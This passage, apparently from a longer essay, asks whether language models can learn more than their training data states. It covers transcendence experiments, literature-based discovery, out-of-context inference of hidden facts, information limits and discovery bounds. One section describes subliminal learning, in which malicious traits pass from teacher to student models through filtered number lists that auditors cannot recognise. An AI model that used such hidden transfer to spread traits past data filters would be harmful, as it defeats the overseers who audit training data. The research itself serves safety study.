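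Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Another commenter called this a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. A defender replied that the post needed only the modest claim that the reward for better prediction doesn't stop at human level. The first critic said he had never disputed this.

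That modest claim still holds, and it refutes the argument that models cannot exceed human level because humans wrote the data. But it gives no reason to expect any particular model to exceed that level.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander compares AI training to a theory of the brain called predictive coding. On this theory, the brain learns by predicting its next sensation and adjusting its connections after each error. People who learned this way still do real arithmetic, so he sees no reason to think that training on prediction limits a model to shallow word-guessing. He is right that we can't tell from the training objective what goes on inside the trained system. But if the theory is correct, dogs' brains also learn by prediction, and dogs don't make scientific discoveries, so training on prediction doesn't guarantee that a model will make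 them either.

One commenter said that by 2024 the question had become partly academic because companies were adding other kinds of training, and this is even more true now. A current model that proves an open conjecture has usually also had a lot of reinforcement learning, so its success is poor evidence of what prediction alone can teach.

### How a model can beat everyone it imitates

A model can also outdo its sources when they know different things or make different mistakes, even if it infers no undiscovered laws. Researchers have tested this directly.

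Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the effect its name. Suppose a model h learns to imitate sources f₁ to fₖ, and let R be the average score on some test. The model transcends its sources if

R(h) > max R(fᵢ),

that is, if it scores higher than the best of them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways for this to happen. In skill denoising, the sources' separate errors cancel out. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the people who know that subject would. In skill generalization, it combines pieces of knowledge from several sources to answer a question that none of them could.

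Denoising works like a majority vote. Suppose three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With eleven such people, the majority would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

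A model that has learned from all three doesn't automatically get this benefit. If two of them said yes and one said no, it gives yes a probability of two-thirds. How often the final answer is right depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a program picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each answer as often as the model's probabilities indicate, so it will be right 70 per cent of the time, like each of its sources. Close to 0, it nearly always picks the most likely answer, which is the majority's, so it will be right 78.4 per cent of the time.

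Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every source is equally likely to answer every question, a perfect imitator's score is the average of its sources' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. In their setting, low temperature is therefore necessary for an imitator to outscore its best source.

The researchers tested the idea on chess by taking about a billion human games from the website Lichess and training small models to predict the next move, leaving out games by players above a certain rating. The models saw only lists of moves, with no board and no rules. At a temperature close to 0, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, presumably ones where weak players tend to blunder in different ways.

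A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and suggest this is why. Players rated 1000 may play like stronger players who make random mistakes, but players rated 1500 seem to share more of their weaknesses.

### Experiments with invented facts

Chess can't show where each piece of a model's knowledge came from, so Abreu and colleagues built an artificial world of about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by some 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Since all the names were invented, these facts couldn't have appeared in the models' earlier training. Simulated experts, each with their own mixture of true and false beliefs, then wrote short paragraphs about this world, and a model learned from the paragraphs.

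In the denoising test, each expert was right about a random share of the facts and believed a plausible falsehood in place of each of the rest. GPT-2, a small model, learned from ten million of their paragraphs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' own accuracy at temperature 1.

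A model can usually be right even when its sources are usually wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. About 20 of the 100 experts name the place where Glimmerhold died, while the other 80 scatter their answers over many other places, so the right answer is still the most common. This would fail with yes-or-no questions, because most of the experts would give the same wrong answer.

Selection doesn't need errors to be random. It needs people to write more about what they know. For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that must hold for a model to beat both:

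E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0.

Here x is a test question, rₓ(a) is the score of source a on it, g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a, and E is the average over the test. Roughly, the condition requires that the source that writes more about a question tends to answer it better. The proof treats the model as a blend of the two sources, a and b. The blend must score higher than each of them, and adding these two requirements gives the condition.

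Suppose a lawyer gets 90 per cent of legal questions right and 30 per cent of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each scores 60 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the blend scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 per cent, even at a temperature of 1. If both write equally about everything, it scores 60 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on the other's subject, it scores 42 per cent. Such a model can beat its best source only if the better source on a subject tends to write more about it, but that isn't enough. If one source is better at everything and also writes more, blending in a weaker source can only lower the score.

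In the matching experiment, each expert knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts. The model still came close to a perfect score when there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own areas.

Generalization was much harder. The researchers gave each expert a single cluster of related facts, then tested the model on questions that needed two facts from different clusters, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received. One expert knew the screenwriter and another knew the award. The researchers used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and showed it 80,000 two-step facts that single experts could work out, to teach it the format. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly. On the questions that no single expert could answer, it got 34 per cent right, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy.

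Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37 per cent. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, here the screenwriter's name, raised it to over 60 per cent. But Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because each step is now a question some expert could answer.

There was a theoretical reason to expect some success. A model could memorise every two-step fact separately, or it could store only the single facts and learn one rule for joining them. The second option is simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the complexity of the rule. With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, the experiment was past that point unless the rule is very complex. The model still failed on about two-thirds of the questions when it had to answer in one go. A model can evidently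 learn both facts without being able to combine them, although large models can sometimes infer facts that no document states.

### Where pooling stops

Errors don't cancel when people share them. If the three people in the voting example had all learned from the same faulty textbook, they would all be wrong about the same questions, and a model that learned from them would be right 70 per cent of the time at any temperature. Real web pages are far from independent, because people copy them and repeat each other's mistakes. Copies of a popular myth can easily outnumber its corrections. Selection might still help if the people who know better write most of the text on a subject, but that isn't true of every subject.

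The definition is also fairly easy to meet. A model transcends its sources when it beats each of them separately, even if they might do just as well by pooling what they know. The three people could get 78.4 per cent themselves by voting. The 100 experts could do the same, and anyone with all their paragraphs could look up the screenwriter and then the award.

The people who have written on the internet will never all meet to pool what they know, so a model that pools it from their writing may know a great deal that is new to each person who uses it. This defeats the human-ceiling argument only if "humans" means any one person rather than everyone together.

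Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, also learned by playing against itself, so it doesn't show what prediction alone can teach. Brahe's journal remains the more ambitious example of that, because the astronomers of 1601 could not have arrived at an elliptical orbit by pooling their beliefs about Mars and taking a vote.

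## How models infer facts that no training document states

Premise U3 is that some of what improves prediction is unstated in the training data. In the 1980s, Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, described the same situation in scientific publishing. He used the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for findings that published papers jointly imply but that nobody has yet put together. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he looked for them in pairs of literatures that were "complementary but disjoint". The two literatures bear on the same question, but the researchers in each field are unaware of the other.

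Swanson's first case, from 1986, was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, he searched the papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. He then searched for papers on these blood properties that didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that patients' platelets, which form clots, tended to clump together, and that an ingredient of fish oil reduces this clumping. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, a connection nobody had noticed before. *EpiphaNet* calls it therapeutically useful.

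An inference like this produces a hypothesis that someone still has to test, and the literature implies many of them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked topics indirectly linked to Raynaud's by how many intermediate topics they shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th.

Swanson's case needed only a few premises. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists other forms of undiscovered public knowledge, including weak pieces of evidence that are meaningful only when added up. Small language models have had limited success at joining two separate facts, but training seems better suited to adding up evidence, because every document adjusts the same parameters.

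### Identifying a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer facts that no training document states. They were interested because removing dangerous information from training data may leave hints in other documents, which a model might piece together. They tested a form of out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts absorbed in training, without seeing them in the prompt, to reach a conclusion that the training data did not state.

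Each of their tests starts from a hidden fact. One procedure uses the fact to generate training documents that give only indirect evidence about it. Another uses it to generate test questions, which must differ in form from the documents and which a model should be able to answer well only if it has learned the fact. The researchers fine-tuned an existing chat model on the documents (trained it further), then asked it the questions with none of the documents in the prompt. They built five tasks this way.

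| Task | Example of a hidden fact | What one training document gives | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | Its distance from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time | The result of one flip | How likely is heads? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What does f compute? |
| Mixture of Functions | The outputs come from either x − 1 or 3x | Three inputs with their outputs | Which functions are in use? |
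| Parity Learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | Whether the sum of some variables is odd | What is X2? |

For the city task, the researchers gave code names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each training document gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one, so the model couldn't rely on nearby cities. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance, in case the model had memorised the true figure.

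If we know only that City 50337 is about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a ring thousands of kilometres across. A second distance narrows this to two areas, and a third usually shows which one is right. Someone with a globe and a piece of string could find the rough location from a handful of documents, but not from any one of them.

Each coded city had 5,045 documents. For 5,040 of them, the researchers paired the city with each of 500 known cities and the four other coded ones, asked for both distance and direction, and phrased each question five ways. In the other five, they asked for the city's distance from itself. The five cities together had 25,225 documents, and the model was trained on each one once.

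The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, each with different codes. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average. The baseline for this question was how often a model gave that name when asked about any of the codes. A model that had learned the five names but not which city each code stood for would score 20 per cent.

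GPT-3.5 might have favoured the right option in multiple-choice questions even before the extra training, so its original performance was the baseline. The trained models beat this too. When asked about a common food in the coded city, they gave the right dish a probability of 57 per cent, although none of the training documents was about food and the four wrong dishes came from nearby countries.

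The models had some help, because every prompt in training and testing described a GPS company that gives cities ID numbers. They had to work out which city each number stood for, but not that the numbers stood for cities.

GPT-3.5 also had some success on the other tasks. It could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, and in a separate run it did well even with functions like x + 883. In the parity task, it gave the right values a probability of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

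The coin task required models to combine the most evidence. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Asked to choose between the two figures, every model preferred 80 per cent, whichever coin it had learned from. But the models trained on the 80 per cent coin preferred that figure more strongly, and the researchers used this difference to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. An overseer who read only the answers would have missed what the models had learned, because the flips had changed their probabilities without correcting their answers.

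### Why the inference probably happens during training

Fine-tuning probably turned "City 50337" into another name for Paris before anyone asked about it. That would lower the penalty on thousands of documents at once, because the model already knew roughly how far Paris is from other cities. The model could instead have memorised the distances and done the geometry only when asked, but Treutlein and colleagues think this is unlikely. They put up to 200 relevant training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, without letting it write out any reasoning. It essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. A model that can't find the answer with the documents in its prompt probably can't find it when it also has to recall them from memory, still without writing anything down.

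This evidence is indirect. The researchers didn't try to get the best results from the prompts, and larger models did better with them. Two hundred documents are also far fewer than 5,045, although increasing the number from 10 to 200 made little or no difference.

### Where the models failed

When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training documents gave distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling it from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues chose five famous cities for this reason, so the 56 per cent figure comes from easier cases.

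GPT-3.5 also failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones, and it struggled with functions that multiply a number and then add to it. When it had to apply one learned function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. It scored above the baseline but still poorly on Mixture of Functions, where the documents contained no name like "City 50337" to which the model could attach what it learned. The researchers concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this kind of reasoning where it matters for safety, because the inferences required would be much more complex.

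In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can infer the explanation for an observation. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data included no examples of these chatbots talking. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84 per cent of the time.

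Even without seeing a conversation, though, it answered "Pangolin" 49 per cent of the time. It couldn't identify the other two chatbots, and seeing replies full of vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, identified none of the three. One success in six attempts, with the name the model already favoured, is weak evidence for a general ability.

Models have also drawn conclusions about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code, the model could state that it writes insecure code.

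### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A patient reader with a map could have worked out which cities the codes stood for. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which the training data contains nothing a reader could recognise as evidence of what the model learns.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. They collect its responses to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might add 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. Software discards any response containing anything but numbers. The researchers then train a second model, the student, on the remaining responses. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers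 "owl".

Harmful traits can pass through the numbers too. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students trained on numbers from malicious teachers gave more malicious answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying the trait they carry.

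Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful references. This suspicion has some merit for a later variant in which the teacher writes ordinary prose. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of the trait in such text. The suspicion seems less plausible for lists of three-digit numbers, where it is harder to see what would count as a meaningful reference.

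In Cloud's experiments, the trait passed only between models that started from the same base model, or very similar ones. A simplified version of the theory explains why. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical parameters, and that fine-tuning then shifts the teacher's by a small amount d. On any prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each parameter affects each output. If the penalty is the squared difference, one small training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own shift is

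d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

The inner product of the student's step and the teacher's update d can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompt was about. The student may therefore pick up part of whatever else d changed while it learns to produce the teacher's numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, its Jacobian J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

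Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that some transfer happens even without a shared start. Using small open models called Pythia, they compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97 per cent of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median rise among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19 per cent did so, with a median rise among them of less than one point. But same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token instead of from its numbers.

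Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, preserving only how often each number came first in a list. In the Pythia family of models, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained. This fits a mechanism proposed in Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, in which making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, and vice versa. In the OLMo family, only 5 to 36 per cent remained, so frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

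### How fragile the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning is a by-product of one training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

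Feng and colleagues have since answered the first point. They trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student trained with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its parameters trained. But with 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly. LoRA therefore makes the effect easier to produce but isn't necessary for it. The point about instructions still stands, because Feng and colleagues used the same instructions in training and testing.

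In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on something closer to knowledge than a fondness for cats. They set up a small neural network that turns four numbers into four others. Because its parameters were random, no web page could have described it. They trained a teacher model on 50,000 examples until it could predict 92 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. The teacher then wrote 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary requests, and software removed anything that contained digits or words from the task. A student model trained on the remaining text could predict 38 per cent of the variation, compared with 27 per cent for the best simple linear formula.

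The student managed this only when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student that learned from the text alone learned to answer with four numbers but learned nothing useful about which numbers to give. Text alone could, however, strengthen an ability the model already had. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 60 per cent after it was trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated requests.

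### What a complete reading would miss

If a team read every document in a training set that included the city documents, they would not find a page stating that City 50337 is Paris. They could work it out by comparing the right pages, but the 3.15 billion web documents in Dolma 3 make about five billion billion pairs, and even the right pair would not be enough, because locating a city takes at least three distances.

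Readers who compared pages of the number lists might notice that some numbers come up oddly often, but not that this has anything to do with owls. To list everything a model will learn from the data, even a perfect reader would also need the model and the training settings. The settings matter because the same 25,800 lists taught one student to favour cats and left another almost unaffected. Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of machine-written data consider how developers will use it.

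These experiments support U3 more than U5, the premise that overseers cannot check everything a model reports. Most of the facts in them are easy to check once someone thinks of the question. Anyone can compare the distances with a map, doctors can give fish oil to patients, and researchers can ask a student model about its favourite animal. But the researchers knew what to ask because they had planted the answers, while an overseer of an ordinary model has no list of facts to ask about.

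### Are planted facts too easy?

One could object that these are toy facts that researchers planted through brief fine-tuning. Every document in the city experiment concerned one of five codes, while the evidence for a real unstated fact might be scattered among billions of irrelevant pages. Treutlein and colleagues accept that this could make inference harder, but suggest that the variety of pretraining data might also help. Tang and colleagues got somewhat closer to pretraining by testing saved copies of Pythia from different stages of it. Transfer through number lists was weak in the early copies and rose sharply in later ones. However, their students still acquired the preference through fine-tuning, so the results don't show what a model infers from its pretraining data.

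A more serious limitation is that the city task only required models to connect a new label to a city already covered in their pretraining data, such as Paris. GPT-3.5 got Ankara wrong because a more famous answer was available, and a real discovery may well be an answer that existing writing makes look unlikely. This gives some support to H3, the premise that models can't get far beyond the record by continuing its patterns. The function task is a partial exception, since nothing in pretraining would favour x + 883 over x + 882, but that function is very simple.

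The reply gives us good reason to doubt that models of this kind were making major discoveries from their training data without anyone noticing. But it doesn't show that reading the data would be enough, because a single fact that every reader misses is a counterexample. GPT-3.5, which is weak by current standards, already learned several such facts. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both models were tested on, although Treutlein and colleagues warn that comparing two models can't establish how the ability grows with size.

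## Arguments that training data limits what a model can know

GPT-3.5 could work out that City 50337 was Paris because thousands of training documents gave its distance from other places. If no document had mentioned the city, the model could not have located it by reasoning. Several arguments that training data limits what a model can know start from cases like this, and some rest on theorems.

### What the data carries

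Information theory gives an exact version of the point. Let W be the facts about the world that interest us, D the training data and M the trained model. The world affects the data and the data affects the model, but the world has no other route to the model:

W → D → M.

The mutual information I(W; D) measures, in bits, how much D reduces our uncertainty about W. The data processing inequality is

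I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D).

Together, the data D and the model M carry I(W; D) + I(W; M | D) bits about the world W. The second term is zero because the model contains no information about the world beyond what is in the data. The total also equals I(W; M) + I(W; D | M), where the second term can't be negative. So I(W; M) can't be larger than I(W; D).

Suppose someone tossed a fair coin on a ferry in 1931. If nobody recorded the result, the data contains zero bits of information about it, and no model can do better than chance. If one passenger wrote it down, and such passengers make a mistake 10 per cent of the time, the data contains about 0.53 bits. No model trained only on that data, however large, can predict the result with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

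This is the soundest form of the human-ceiling argument, but I(W; D) depends on what is in the documents, whether or not anyone has understood them. Brahe's journal contained as much information about the orbit of Mars before Kepler studied it as afterwards. The inequality therefore limits a model to what its data implies, which is compatible with U3, the premise that models can pick up unstated facts.

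The limit is also very high. The estimate of 1.61 nats per token for the entropy of text equals about 2.3 bits, so a dataset of 15 trillion tokens could carry up to 35 trillion bits, or more than four terabytes. Most of that only reflects how writers happened to phrase things, but even a small share could hold a lot of knowledge, since the equations of a physical theory fit on a page. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), an essay in the form of a short story, complains that when people hear a quantity has a bound, they tend to assume the bound is of a familiar size.

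The inequality applies only to what a model learns from its training data. A model that can search the web or run a laboratory can also learn about the world in those ways. The inequality doesn't restrict mathematics either. A theorem is true in every possible world, so there is no uncertainty about W to reduce, and both sides of the inequality are zero. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a model proving something new, as OpenAI's model did with the Navier–Stokes problem.

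### Learners with limited computing power

Mutual information includes everything that follows from the data, however long it would take to work out. By this measure, anyone who has the product of two large primes has all the information about its factors, although finding them may be infeasible. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information for learners with limited computing time.

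AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without any human games, is a puzzle for classical measures of information. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so by these measures the trained network contains hardly any information. Yet the network is large and plays better than any person.

Their measure considers every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T. The cost of a program is

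|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is its length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to write down whatever it fails to predict. Let P* be the program with the lowest cost. Its length, |P*|, is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this much time can find. The second term, for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such a learner.

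Data can have a simple explanation that no feasible training would find. One example is the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed of k bits into n random-looking bits. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed, so the output's classical entropy is only k bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any learner limited to polynomial time, the entropy is close to n bits and the epiplexity, the amount of structure the learner can extract, is close to a constant.

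Finzi and colleagues, however, conclude from Conway's Game of Life that a learner with limited computing time can acquire more structure than the process that generated its data contains. In the game, a few rules switch cells on a grid on or off. Someone could write these rules without ever having seen the objects they produce, such as gliders, which travel across the grid. A learner with unlimited time could run the rules and ignore the objects, but one with less time does better by learning what kinds of object there are and how they behave, which takes a longer program than the rules.

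This is consistent with the data processing inequality, since facts about gliders follow from the rules and the starting grid. But it undermines H2, the premise that a model only continues the patterns in its record, if H2 means that a model can't acquire concepts its sources lacked. Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee the structure will be useful for any particular task.

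### Birthdays and sums

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts, which a model can work out from rules it has learned, from arbitrary facts, which don't follow from anything else. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison. But no rule determines a stranger's birthday, so someone has to record it before a model can learn it.

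Kalai and Vempala use an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, to work out how many arbitrary facts a dataset is missing. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the dataset's only mention of that person's birthday. Each of those 2,000 would be new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 statements. They make up a fifth of the dataset, so the next statement from the same sources has about a one-in-five chance of being new. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

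Now take a calibrated model. Roughly, this means that if we group statements by how likely the model is to produce them, each group turns up as often in the model's output as in real text. Such a model will state birthdays it has never seen about a fifth of the time. It has no evidence about which date is right, so nearly all of these statements will be false. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of a model's statements that are false is at least

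μ − CE − 3e⁻ᵐ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N).

Here μ is the share of facts seen exactly once, CE is the model's calibration error, m measures how heavily false statements outnumber true ones, and N is the number of documents. The third term is negligible only when false statements vastly outnumber true ones. With a million documents and δ at 5 per cent, the last term is about half a percentage point.

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) notes that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the once-seen estimate to models that can decline to answer, though a model that says "I don't know" avoids a false statement without supplying the birthday.

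The human-ceiling argument is right that a model cannot learn a fact such as someone's birthday from training if the data contains no trace of it. However, the data does not have to state the birthday explicitly. A school register, an age on a gravestone and a letter of 3 May thanking an aunt for a present could together narrow the date down a good deal.

### Facts seen once and new discoveries

A scientific discovery seems to fall between a birthday, which can't be worked out from other facts, and a sum, which can. The training data doesn't settle the answer, but it makes some guesses better than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends Kalai and Vempala's theory to such cases.

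Uzunoglu and colleagues define a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data. In the original theory, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so a model has essentially no chance of making a discovery. They instead assume a "frontier" of plausible unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the data. Almost all unseen statements beyond the frontier are false.

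If a model's statements from the frontier have an average probability γ of being true, it will make

γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every false statement there. At γ = 0.5, that is one discovery per falsehood. At 0.1, there are nine falsehoods per discovery. At 0.9, there are nine discoveries per falsehood, but most of them will be modest steps that the data already made likely.

The theory also gives a ceiling. The expected share of the model's statements that are discoveries is at most

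β(μ + CE + sampling error).

If 20 per cent of the facts in the training data appear only once, and no candidate is more than 50 per cent likely to be true, the ceiling is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent, ignoring the error terms. The floor also depends on how much of the model's unseen output misses the frontier. If a quarter does, and every candidate is at least 10 per cent likely to be true, the floor is 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 1.5 per cent.

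A ceiling of 10 per cent on the share of statements that are discoveries doesn't cap the number of discoveries, because a model can keep making statements. A thousand statements might include a hundred discoveries, counting repeats, and at least a hundred equally plausible falsehoods, and someone would then have to tell them apart. The ceiling also rises with the calibration error, so it constrains a model much less if developers have trained it to seek promising new claims instead of imitating the mix of statements in its sources.

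### Tests on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether seeing a fact once helps a model. They further trained two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, to propose materials. Each prompt listed the chemical elements, the desired properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and the model had to name the exact formula. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project database. The test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

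The researchers kept the number of training examples the same but varied how many involved a set of elements that no other example shared. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, are both made of hydrogen and oxygen, so neither would count if both were present.

With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3 per cent of the test formulas when none of its training examples had a set of elements seen only once, 22.5 per cent when half did, and 27.8 per cent when all did. Without the crystal structure, its scores were about seven points lower, but the gain from none to all was almost the same. In a sample of the test materials, 72.3 per cent had a set of elements absent from the training examples, so the model couldn't have done this well by adjusting formulas it had seen for the same elements.

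Training data in which more sets of elements appear only once is usually more varied as well, which might explain the gain. To check this, the researchers built training datasets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 sets of elements, and changed only how many of those sets appeared once. Discoveries still increased as more sets appeared only once. When the researchers trained the model on the same examples three or five times, its calibration got worse on data with a high share of these sets and the benefit disappeared, as the theory predicts.

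The second test used DNA. Each model received a 200-letter sequence and the activity changes scientists had measured in three cell types, and had to name the single edit that caused them. The first stage of training used 20,000 examples, and the second used 4,000 with written reasoning. An example counted as once-seen if no other training sequence overlapped with it by more than 150 letters. Again, both models identified more of the held-out edits as the share of once-seen examples rose, after both stages of training and with either one attempt or 16.

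Discovery also came with more errors when the test materials resembled the training data. But on the later materials, 98 to 99 per cent of the model's output was already unseen, and the model gave correct answers in place of some false ones when the once-seen rate was higher.

The word "discovery" somewhat overstates the result, because people had already recorded every answer and the prompt included part of the solution. The test also matches the theory only loosely, since a once-seen fact is a single statement in the theory but a set of elements in the materials test. Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so nobody can yet use the formula to calculate how much a given model might discover. Still, these models named formulas that were absent from their training examples and newer than their pretraining data, which is hard to reconcile with the claim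 that a model can know only what its documents state.

### Two causes that fit the same data

A survey of 100 people might find that 50 use their phones in bed and 40 of those sleep badly, while only 10 of the other 50 sleep badly. Perhaps the phones keep people awake. Or perhaps 50 people sleep badly for other reasons, and most of them reach for their phones because they can't sleep.

| | Phones cause bad sleep | Bad sleep causes phone use |
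|---|---|---|
| Bad sleepers among phone users | 80% | 80% |
| Bad sleepers among everyone else | 20% | 20% |
| Bad sleepers if everybody puts the phone away | 20% | 50% |

Both explanations predict the same survey results, but they predict different outcomes if someone intervenes. Surveying a million people would only make the same percentages more precise. The survey contains zero bits of information about which explanation is right, and by the data processing inequality, processing the answers can't add any. A model trained only on the survey might predict the next person's answers well, but it couldn't determine whether putting the phone away would help.

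In *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, Rosco Hunter (2024) agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model that can't act on its environment can't generate new knowledge about it. But he argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, just as a text is a sequence of words, so a system that learns to predict suitable actions could carry out its own experiments.

Hunter concedes more than he needs to, because a model can also learn from other people's interventions. If a document reports that researchers took the phones away from a randomly chosen half of the group and that this half slept no better, a model can use that result to distinguish between the two explanations. Training data contains many such reports, including clinical trials, repair manuals and complaints about failed recipes. The DNA dataset is a clear example because each record pairs an edit with its measured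 effect. Even a diary entry by someone who picked up the phone after lying awake for two hours is weak evidence that sleeplessness leads to phone use.

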